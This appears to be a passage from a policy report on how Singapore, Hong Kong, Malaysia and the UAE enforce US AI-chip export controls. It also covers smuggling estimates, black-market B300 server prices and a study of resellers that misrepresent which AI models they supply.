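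Singapore can impose its own restrictions without a UN resolution. It did so against Russia in March 2022, with measures that included a ban on exporting electronics and computers on its control list. It has no equivalent measure against China.

Singapore's brokering law, part of the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, covers someone in Singapore who arranges a contract that is likely to move controlled goods from one foreign country to another, even if the goods never pass through Singapore. But Singapore Customs' *Brokering* lists only a few categories for which a broker must register, mainly weapons, ammunition, explosives and related military software and technology, and none of them includes AI chips. For other goods, a broker needs a permit only if an official requires one, or if the broker knows of, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, a use connected with nuclear, chemical or biological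 weapons or the missiles that deliver them. A consultant in Singapore who introduces a Malaysian server dealer to a Chinese online retailer would therefore not normally need a permit.

That gap matters because most of the chips sold through Singapore never enter the country. CNA reported that Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, but products physically delivered there brought in less than 1 percent. The larger figure shows where customers were billed, and multinational companies often handle billing through one office, so it doesn't measure smuggling. But customs officers in Singapore can't inspect most of these goods. If the government extended the brokering law to AI chips, the law could reach people who arrange the deals from Singapore.

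Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) treats software as technology, and treats making technology available on a computer in Singapore to someone abroad as transmitting it. Singapore would therefore have less need than the US Commerce Department to stretch the meaning of "export" if it wanted to control models hosted on its territory. The minister would first have to add the models to the control list, and a developer could still argue that a customer who only receives answers never has access to the software.

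The Monetary Authority of Singapore requires banks to freeze the assets of people on UN lists and to carry out Singapore's own measures on Russia. It does not require them to freeze assets because of an OFAC listing. Banks must also check their customers and report suspected proceeds of crime. These duties became more relevant to chip dealers after Singapore prosecutors began to treat lies about servers as fraud.

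### The Singapore server case

In February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore arrested nine people after reports that local intermediaries were moving Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. Two, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, worked for the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The home affairs minister said the inquiry had started with an anonymous tip-off, not an American request, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*. The servers in the case went to Malaysia, but the minister did not know whether they had stayed there.

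Prosecutors allege that Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. If so, Li got the hardware by posing as a compute business. The police have blocked the sale of a house that Wei allegedly bought partly with the proceeds, valued at about S$55 million.

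In November 2026, Singapore brought 41 charges against a fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. Shi is an officer of two companies that bought 917 servers from an Aperia company. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026) puts the servers' total value at more than US$100 million. Wei and the Aperia companies have said they will contest all the charges, and Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* on 6 July. All five defendants' cases are pending, and Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027.

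The fraud charge avoids most of the difficulties of an export case, because prosecutors don't have to prove that a server contained a controlled chip or that it reached China. The offence, which Singapore added to its Penal Code in 2020, focuses on the lie and the intention behind it rather than any loss to the supplier, so it is simpler to use than American wire fraud against a broker who paid the full price. A reseller in Singapore who lied to an AI developer about who would use the accounts could face the same charge, if prosecutors proved that the lie was dishonest or fraudulent. They do not appear to have brought such a case.

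The charges against Shi concern buying the servers, not lying to a manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that his companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud, and that he consented to the purchases. If that theory succeeds, a dealer in Singapore could be guilty of money laundering for buying servers that someone else obtained with a false end-user statement. American export law has a similar rule about dealing in goods after a violation, but in this case the underlying crime is an offence under Singaporean law.

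Singapore's prosecutors can't rely on fraud law if nobody lies, so they have little to charge when a supplier never asks about the end user, or hears the truth and sells anyway.

### Singapore since the November rule

Since the United States announced its rule on remote access, which also requires licences for chips sent to Singapore, Singapore's government has offered more practical help while keeping its legal position. On 17 November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. A week later he said that the two governments were working on a mechanism for America to "do its own enforcement", according to the newspaper's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore had already facilitated American checks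 in June 2025, when BIS officers inspected Megaspeed.

American officers could inspect buildings in Singapore with its consent, but this would not help with goods that never enter the country. Wong said the government knows exactly how chips are deployed in local data centres, but acknowledged that it lacks full information about where chips sold through Singapore end up.

Wong thinks Singapore can manage a fall in trade that only passes through the country, but he is more concerned about the supply of chips to local companies and data centres. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes shipments stalling in December while suppliers review the new rule, and mentions unconfirmed reports that Nvidia has paused or reduced its own shipments. Singapore therefore gains more from convincing BIS that its data centres are safe than from protecting its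 brokers.

### Hong Kong

Hong Kong enforces UN sanctions through its United Nations Sanctions Ordinance, on instructions from China's foreign ministry. It has no law for enforcing another government's sanctions. In October 2022 a yacht linked to Alexei Mordashov, a Russian businessman under American and European sanctions, anchored in the harbour. John Lee, Hong Kong's leader, said the city would not act on sanctions that had no legal basis there.

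Its bank regulator takes the same position. In August 2020, a day after the United States sanctioned Lee and ten other officials, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks that unilateral foreign sanctions had "no legal status" in Hong Kong and created no obligations under its law. It asked banks deciding whether to keep a sanctioned customer to consider their duty to treat customers fairly, but it did not forbid them to follow American sanctions.

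Many Hong Kong banks follow American sanctions anyway. Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, whom OFAC had listed, said in November 2020 that she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home. An AI broker blocked by OFAC is likewise unlikely to get an account from a bank with American business. A broker that OFAC hasn't listed is in a much better position, because a Hong Kong bank has no local duty to ask whether the broker's servers needed an American licence.

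Beijing has also avoided forcing Hong Kong's banks to choose between complying with US sanctions and complying with Chinese law. In August 2021 it considered extending China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law to Hong Kong, which could have exposed banks there to lawsuits for complying with OFAC sanctions. It postponed the decision and does not appear to have returned to it.

Hong Kong requires importers and exporters to hold licences for strategic goods, but its control list follows international regimes and does not include BIS's special category for AI chips. A separate ordinance prohibits services that assist weapons of mass destruction. Neither rule usually covers someone in Hong Kong who arranges a sale of commercial AI servers from Malaysia to Shenzhen.

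Hong Kong is also a convenient place to put a company between a buyer and a seller. A company there needs a local secretary, but its directors can live anywhere. Since 2018 companies have had to keep a register of the people who control them, which the police can inspect but the public can't. A chip supplier in California therefore has to ask the company itself who owns it. Several of the people and companies in the American chip cases had links to Hong Kong. In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List because so many suspected shell companies had used them.

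Payments through Hong Kong can weaken American jurisdiction. Since 2000, HSBC has settled dollar payments between banks in the city through a local system, so a dollar transfer from one Hong Kong company to another can settle without passing separately through New York. This gives OFAC less basis for claiming that an American bank performed a service. The practical advantage is limited because HSBC has its own American business and has already paid heavily for sanctions violations.

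The threat to withhold chips has little force in Hong Kong. BIS stopped treating the city as a separate destination from China in December 2020, so a company headquartered there already faces the restrictions on Chinese companies. The November rule therefore changed little for Hong Kong, and its government does not appear to have responded with new controls. The threat to cut off access to dollars is stronger, because Hong Kong is a major financial centre and has pegged its currency to the dollar since 1983.

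### Malaysia

Malaysia also recognises only UN sanctions, as its home minister told visiting US Treasury officials in May 2024. Its central bank requires banks to freeze the assets of people on the UN lists or a national terrorism list, but not the assets of people whom only OFAC has listed.

Malaysia, however, has gone further than Singapore on AI chips. Its Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers exports, transit, transhipment and some brokering of listed goods. In July 2025 the trade ministry began to require permits for American high-performance AI chips that leave or pass through the country. It relied on a power over unlisted goods while it considered whether to add the chips to its strategic list. The Act's brokering controls are written for listed items, so a consultant in Kuala Lumpur who arranges a sale from Thailand to China could argue that neither those controls nor the exit permit applies.

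The permit also doesn't cover remote access. A data centre in Johor that rents its chips to a Chinese company needs no Malaysian permit because the chips stay in place, although it may now need an American licence. Importing the chips requires no Malaysian licence either. As of mid-November 2026, the law did not require data centres to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Nvidia's own rules partly filled the gap by requiring its cloud partners to collect some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

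On 12 November Malaysia's investment, trade and industry minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also said that some tenants had rented data centre space, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Johari later said that the disclosure requirement would cover only chips subject to American export controls. A data centre bill is due in Parliament in 2027 but still needs the government's approval, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

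The value of these disclosures will depend on inspections. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that electricity use can't reveal how many chips a building contains. One megawatt could mean about 1,430 H100s or 1,000 of the more powerful B200s, even if the chips ran at full rated power and nothing else used electricity. Cooling, storage and idle chips make the estimate much less accurate. Inspectors could use serial numbers to check whether the imported chips were still there, but Johari did not say whether operators would have to report those numbers.

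A customer register would be harder to build. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements, and a company that rents out only space and power may not know who uses its tenants' chips. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of buyers.

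Malaysia has a lot to lose from the restrictions. Industry estimates in the Straits Times report on smuggling suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, also in The Straits Times, reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is small for the whole economy, but the losses would fall mainly on one industry and its lenders.

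Malaysia can't simply side with Washington because it needs American chips to fill its data centres and, at present, Chinese customers to pay for many of them.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE enforces UN sanctions and its own terrorism list. Its central bank expects banks to freeze the assets of people on those lists, assess the risk of financing weapons proliferation and report suspicious payments. The central bank doesn't enforce OFAC's list, but it has acted on the risk created by US sanctions. In March 2023, it cancelled the licence of the Abu Dhabi branch of MTS Bank, a Russian bank that the United States had sanctioned about a month earlier, and cited the sanctions risk.

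A 2021 UAE federal law regulates the export, transit and brokering of goods that could contribute to weapons proliferation, and it applies in the free zones too. Because the law is about weapons, someone arranging a sale of commercial AI servers probably would not normally need a permit.

**Free zones** in the UAE are areas with their own company registries and business rules, and many allow full foreign ownership of companies. They are useful to ordinary traders, but they make it harder to find out who owns or controls a company. In its 2020 evaluation of the UAE, the FATF counted 39 separate company registries and found that their checks on ownership were uneven. Two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, also have their own commercial laws and financial regulators. Brokers registered in any of the zones are still subject to federal criminal and anti-money-laundering law.

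During its two years on the FATF's grey list, the UAE investigated more money laundering, imposed larger penalties and improved access to ownership information. This suggests that pressure on a hub's financial reputation can improve supervision, although the FATF did not ask the UAE to enforce American chip rules.

The UAE's chip commitments came out of direct bargaining with the United States. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the country's national security adviser, promised to stop buying Chinese equipment and to divest from Chinese companies. That helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE government had also committed to align its national security regulations more closely with America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

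That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The detailed conditions are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop G42's customers from passing computing power on to others.

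In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to a more favourable country group under its export rules, citing the country's commitment to prevent diversion. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that advanced AI chips still need a licence unless the recipient is approved. Approved recipients include UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days, until around April 2027. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

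According to Holland & Knight, the November rule kept this approach, and chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the deal involves only pre-approved parties. The rule also abolished an older programme for approving individual data centres, under which host countries might have had to give assurances about how the chips were used. The UAE does not appear to have adopted a new policy on brokers in response. An independent compute broker in a Dubai free zone gains little from the UAE government's bargain with Washington because it is not pre-approved.

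### Do hubs cooperate only when they have something to lose?

Many people suspect that the hubs help the United States because chips or dollars are at stake, or because a broker has broken local law, rather than because they agree with American policy. The evidence mostly supports this, but it is hard to prove because ministers rarely explain their motives and the same action can serve several purposes.

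Malaysia's public position on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, changed within eight days in November 2026. On 10 November, Johari said the company was not under investigation. Two days later, he said he could not see what law would apply if it had bought chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 13 November, when new American controls were expected, his ministry said it was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips. By 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia was investigating the company and telling data centres to comply, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports.

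Malaysian law had not changed that week, and Johari said on the 18th that he had still seen no documents proving re-export. American pressure therefore explains the change better than new evidence does, although public anger over the Nvidia scandal probably contributed. After BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the listed firms, which goes beyond what an Entity List entry generally requires.

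A hub decides what its own law prohibits, but American threats over ordinary trade can influence that decision, as can threats over chips and dollars. Malaysia introduced its permit rule a week after President Trump threatened a 25 percent tariff on its exports. Smuggling chips out of Malaysia now breaks Malaysian law partly because of American pressure. In October 2025 Malaysia also signed a trade agreement with the United States that included commitments on export controls, though the agreement's status has been uncertain since the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind it.

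Singapore's server case fits the claim less well. The police investigated without an American request, long before BIS required licences for chips going to Singapore. But when they made the arrests, American officials were already asking whether DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore, so the government knew that its access to chips could be at risk. Ministers have consistently said the case was needed to protect the country's reputation as an honest place to do business, which is a reason to punish lying whatever they think of American policy towards China.

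Singapore has been willing to impose its own export controls when it agrees with their purpose. It imposed an export ban on Russia, despite some harm to its own interests, because its leaders regarded the invasion of Ukraine as a threat to the principle that protects small countries. Singapore could write a similar rule for AI chips, so the lack of one suggests that its leaders object to enforcing this American policy.

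Hong Kong's government has refused to recognise American sanctions, and it gains nothing from cooperating on chips that the city can't freely buy. The city's banks do cooperate, because they would otherwise lose their access to dollars. American officials trying to stop a Hong Kong broker will therefore get further by imposing blocking sanctions than by asking the government to prosecute.

Hubs can't act on evidence they don't have, so not every failure is a sign of unwillingness. Singapore asked the United States for information about Megaspeed, and Wong said that "not all of it was forthcoming". A minister said that Super Micro had given investigators very little help, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) records that nearly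 three weeks after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, the United States had not approached Singapore about the involvement of local companies in the alleged scheme. American officials may have had good reason to keep an investigation confidential.

Under the November rule, most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia now need an American licence, and BIS is due to receive monthly reports on the rest. BIS will therefore soon have much of the list that Johari asked for, and could share it.

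Threats also work better if cooperation brings some relief. *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, by the Singapore analyst Chen, argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. Singapore had prosecuted brokers and admitted American inspectors, but BIS still put it under the same licence requirement as countries that had done less. The UAE made specific promises and received approvals for named companies, some of which will expire unless BIS renews them. The prospect of expiry gives G42 a reason to keep its promises after the chips arrive. Singapore does not yet know what it would have to do to have the licence requirement lifted.

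## Does enforcement push the trade into informal markets?

Enforcement pushes some of the trade into informal markets, but these seem to replace only part of what Chinese buyers lose. By late 2026 dealers in Shenzhen were asking several times the American price for a smuggled AI server, and Chinese developers were reportedly still short of computing power. There is much less evidence on model access, and nobody appears to have measured whether unofficial resale grows or shrinks after a developer closes a reseller's accounts.

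### Shrinking, moving and going underground

Suppose the November 2026 rule cuts a Chinese laboratory off from the chips it rents in Johor. If the laboratory trains a smaller model instead, the trade has shrunk. If it rents chips from an ordinary cloud company in another country, the trade has moved but still produces contracts and invoices that an investigator can read. If it buys smuggled servers from a dealer in Shenzhen, the trade has gone to an unauthorised seller, and perhaps to unregulated payments too. Only the Shenzhen purchase adds to the informal market, but people often cite moves abroad as proof that controls drive trade underground.

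Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays a November 2025 Financial Times report that Alibaba, ByteDance and others had moved more of their training to Southeast Asia since April 2025. They did this by leasing capacity from non-Chinese operators, not by smuggling, and most lawyers then thought such leases were legal.

The **displacement rate** is the growth in informal trade divided by the fall in formal trade. For example, if formal trade falls by 80 units and informal trade grows by 30, the displacement rate is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, and total trade falls by 50 units. Enforcement increases total trade only if the rate is above 100 percent.

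The calculation is useful only if enforcement caused both changes. Demand for AI chips is growing so fast that informal trade would probably have grown anyway. The rate also has no meaning for a product that never had a legal market. Nvidia never had the licence it needed to sell its B300 chip in China, so smugglers had no formal sales there to replace.

A second calculation gives the broker's **break-even price**, the price at which the shipments that arrive cover the cost of those that are lost. Suppose he buys five servers at $500,000 each and customs officers seize one. He has spent $2.5 million and has four servers to sell, so he must charge $625,000 for each, 25 percent above cost. In general, the break-even price is the cost divided by the share of shipments that arrive. Losing half of them doubles the price, and losing four in five multiplies it by five. Extra seizures therefore raise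 the break-even price most when seizures are already common. A real broker would also charge for bribes, delays and the risk of prison.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In the best-known early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the computing capacity that China acquired that year for training models. But the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent, because CNAS extrapolated from a small number of known cases.

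The newest full estimate comes from *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit compares a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100 and leaves out memory and software, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

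To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000. The evidence behind them is uneven. One Super Micro defendant has pleaded guilty, whereas BIS listed Megaspeed in November without alleging that it had diverted any chips. Epoch AI allows that the true figure for Megaspeed could be zero.

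The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters even more. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the trade, so it counts each known chip as roughly four. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling. It also considers detection rates as low as 10 percent plausible, and it gives the upper end as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

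For the other method, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the estimated number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was about 530,000 from the case-based method and about 700,000 from the dealer-based one. This agreement only modestly supports the result because some transactions appear in both sets of evidence. Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the final range, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent.

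Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, as smugglers switched to more powerful ones. Stricter controls in 2025 gave buyers more reason to use smugglers, but demand for computing power was rising too. No comparable estimate yet covers 2026, when enforcement became much tougher.

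Other evidence confirms that the trade exists but doesn't establish its size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but differences in record-keeping could explain part of it. For example, Malaysia may have recorded a shipment as going to Singapore while China recorded it as coming from Malaysia. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted chips worth $13.4 million, and university purchases worth another $1.7 million. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents.

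In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia said the following month that it had already lost about $2.5 billion in sales because of the change and would lose about $8 billion more by late July. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of banned chips into China over roughly the same period. On those figures, informal sales replaced roughly 10 percent of the lost formal sales.

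The rate is higher when measured in computing power, because many of the smuggled chips were far more powerful than the H20. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, the lost H20s come to about 128,000 H100-equivalents and the smuggled chips to about 44,000, or 34 percent as much. Treating all the smuggling in those months as new biases both results upward, while counting only the sales that reporters found biases them downward. The computing-power figure also undervalues the H20, whose large memory makes it better at running models than its speed suggests.

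Users could see that smuggling had not filled the gap. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI services in mid-2025. Moonshot joked publicly about how slow its new model was.

### What black-market prices show

The price data are more recent than the estimates of quantity. The table tracks the price of one product, a server with eight B300 chips. Its figures come from Reuters, cited in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*; the Financial Times, cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*; and the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), in *倒卖B300* (2026). For November, the sources are the Washington Post, cited in The Insider's *WP*, and the South China Morning Post, cited in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia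 B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

| Date | Price in China, yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million | The Standard |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million | 财经杂志, The Standard |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | More than 15 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | More than 17 million | 财经杂志 |
| November 2026 | 20 to 22 million | The Insider, Freedom Bunker |

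In late 2025 the Chinese price was only about 14 percent above the American price of $500,000. A broker who paid the American price needed at least seven in eight shipments to arrive to break even. Either smuggling must have been fairly safe, or brokers must have been paying less than the American price. By April the gap had grown to about 80 percent.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American prices in November vary because reports differ on the American price. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* uses $500,000 to $600,000, which makes the Chinese price five to six times as high. The South China Morning Post found American listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 4 times as high.

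Even at a price of 2.5 times cost, a broker could lose 60 percent of his shipments and still break even. Smugglers are unlikely to have been losing nearly that many, so much of the premium was probably profit from scarcity, shared among a long chain of middlemen. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* relays one trader's claim that people in the business had earned about $15 million a month. Enforcement can therefore make smuggling harder and, by raising the price, give more people a reason to try it. According to Caijing, restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners had all joined the B300 trade.

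Most of the rise in prices came before the November rule. The price rose by about 13 million yuan before 10 October and by 3 to 5 million afterwards. Reuters' sources linked the spring increase to the Super Micro prosecution in March. Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia then closed some of the routes that traders had used.

American enforcement was one of several causes. Chinese customs officers blocked Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had approved their export, which cut off a legal alternative. Several Chinese developers reported that use of their models had risen six- or sevenfold within months. Memory chips had also become more expensive everywhere.

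A higher price doesn't prove that fewer chips are arriving, since demand may have grown faster than supply. But there are some signs of a real shortage. A reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" to buy or rent, which left A100s from 2020 among the best alternatives. The Financial Times found in June that renting chips in China cost at least as much as in the United States, whereas smuggled supply had once made it cheaper. One trader expected the remaining stock to run out within two or three months, though traders' forecasts deserve some suspicion because they profit from talk of scarcity.

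Many of the advertised servers may not exist. Caijing followed a middleman who went to Shenzhen in August to find B300s. One evening he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, and all of them turned out to be middlemen. After two months he had not completed a sale. Asking prices may therefore be higher than what buyers pay. Estimates of smuggling that multiply the number of sellers by the volume each one claims could also be too high, because several sellers may be advertising the same server.

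Outside China, the November rule seems to have increased supply. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and Freedom Bunker attributes the sales to Southeast Asian operators reducing their exposure. In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November. If these second-hand chips reach buyers who use them openly, the rule will have moved computing power away from China. But a wide price gap and a large stock of used servers also help smugglers, so the result depends on how well BIS and local governments track the resales.

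### The market in resold model access

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", its term for services that sell indirect access to restricted models without disclosing how they obtain it. The study started with papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow service. The study then traced those services' addresses to other projects and found 17 services used in 187 academic papers. Academics who publish their code aren't typical customers, so these figures can't measure the whole market.

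The researchers bought access from three of the services and tested whether they supplied the models they advertised. The main test sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. It covered eight models at each service, or 24 combinations. In 11 of the 24, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the answers matched the right model but differed substantially from those of its official version.

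Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. A service can also perform poorly when the identity test matches the right model, as it did for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a set of medical exam questions, that model scored about 84 percent through the official service but about 37 percent through the three resellers. The researchers could not establish why the scores differed.

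Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like cheating, because the answers matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to substitute. The test also made mistakes when Zhang and colleagues tried it on models whose identity they knew, wrongly flagging 3 percent of honest cases and missing 5 percent of substitutions. At a 3 percent rate, the 24 results would include fewer than one false alarm on average. But the trial used only three honest services, which the researchers had set up themselves, and real ones may be harder to judge.

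Zhang and colleagues don't extend these results to the 14 services they did not test. None of the eight models was Anthropic's, so the study can't establish how often customers who pay a transfer station for Claude receive it. It also can't provide a displacement rate, because it has no measurements from before and after a crackdown. Four of the 17 services had closed by the end of the study, but the researchers don't attribute the closures to enforcement.

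Resold access usually costs less than the official price, while smuggled chips cost more. One reason is that a smuggled server is scarce and can go to only one buyer, whereas a reseller can share one account among many customers or give them a cheaper model than they paid for. Some of the discount may come from defrauding the developer or the customer, so low prices for Claude logins are weak evidence that enforcement has failed.

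### Have Chinese developers slowed down?

If informal markets fully replaced what Chinese developers lost, controls would not delay their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, describes delays at one developer and expected delays at another. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. A source said American developers' safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The new limits on rented computing power could postpone the release to early 2027 or later.

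Moonshot normally releases major models about six months apart. According to a source, it expects this gap to grow to a year or more in the worst case, if it loses all its overseas computing power, because capacity in China could not make up the difference. The source also said that the safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work.

All of these sources were anonymous, and a developer that is running late has a reason to blame Washington. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models several times its size. If that is true, the shortage is hurting Z.AI less than the missed release date suggests.

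Safeguards against distillation and limits on computing power probably work at different speeds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) that the safeguards affect the later stages of training, when developers refine an existing model. Limits on computing power matter more for the long initial runs that produce a new flagship, so the effect of the November rule may not be visible until well into 2027.

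Moonshot's response includes outcomes that a displacement rate has to separate. The company reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which reduced the trade. It also looked for capacity in Europe, which would move the trade. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* relays a CNBC report that the company had discussed clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. The November rule also covers Europe, and if the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would exceed its threshold 24 times over.

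The Reuters source said Moonshot also switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Safeguards at two developers may therefore shift distillation to their competitors, even if no informal broker gains a customer.

Chinese chips are another possible substitute, and using them is not informal trade. They have been unreliable for training. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on them. In Lin's article, the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether they can sustain long training runs.

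### Lessons from Russia, crypto exchanges and spyware

Imports to Russia since 2022 are easier to measure than smuggled AI chips, because many of Russia's suppliers publish customs data. In a 2023 paper for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the sanctions, particularly in banned goods. This extra trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia.

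But Russia also found other suppliers, above all in China. The Kyiv School of Economics' research institute estimated that Russian imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-invasion level. That figure measures value, so it understates the fall in quantity when prices rise. A hypothetical buyer who spends 10 percent less while prices rise by half gets 40 percent fewer goods. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that Chinese exporters charged Russia about 87 percent more for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while the price of the same goods elsewhere rose by about 9 percent. Some of that difference may reflect a change in the products sold.

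Buyers in the chip trade also use third countries and pay higher prices. They may not be able to replace blocked supplies as fully as Russia did, because Russia mostly needed ordinary components that many companies make and distributors stock in large numbers. Nvidia designs nearly all the AI chips that Chinese buyers want, and it can refuse to repair them. However, a Chinese laboratory can rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips, an option that a Russian missile factory doesn't have for its components.

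Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, is the usual example of a business that came back after enforcement. OFAC blocked it in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. American prosecutors allege that it changed its wallet addresses daily so that other exchanges would not recognise them. In March 2025 police in the United States, Germany and Finland seized its websites and servers, and Tether froze about $28 million of Garantex customers' stablecoins. Grinex, a new exchange, soon took over many of those customers. OFAC blocked Grinex in August 2025 and said that Garantex employees had created it to get around the sanctions.

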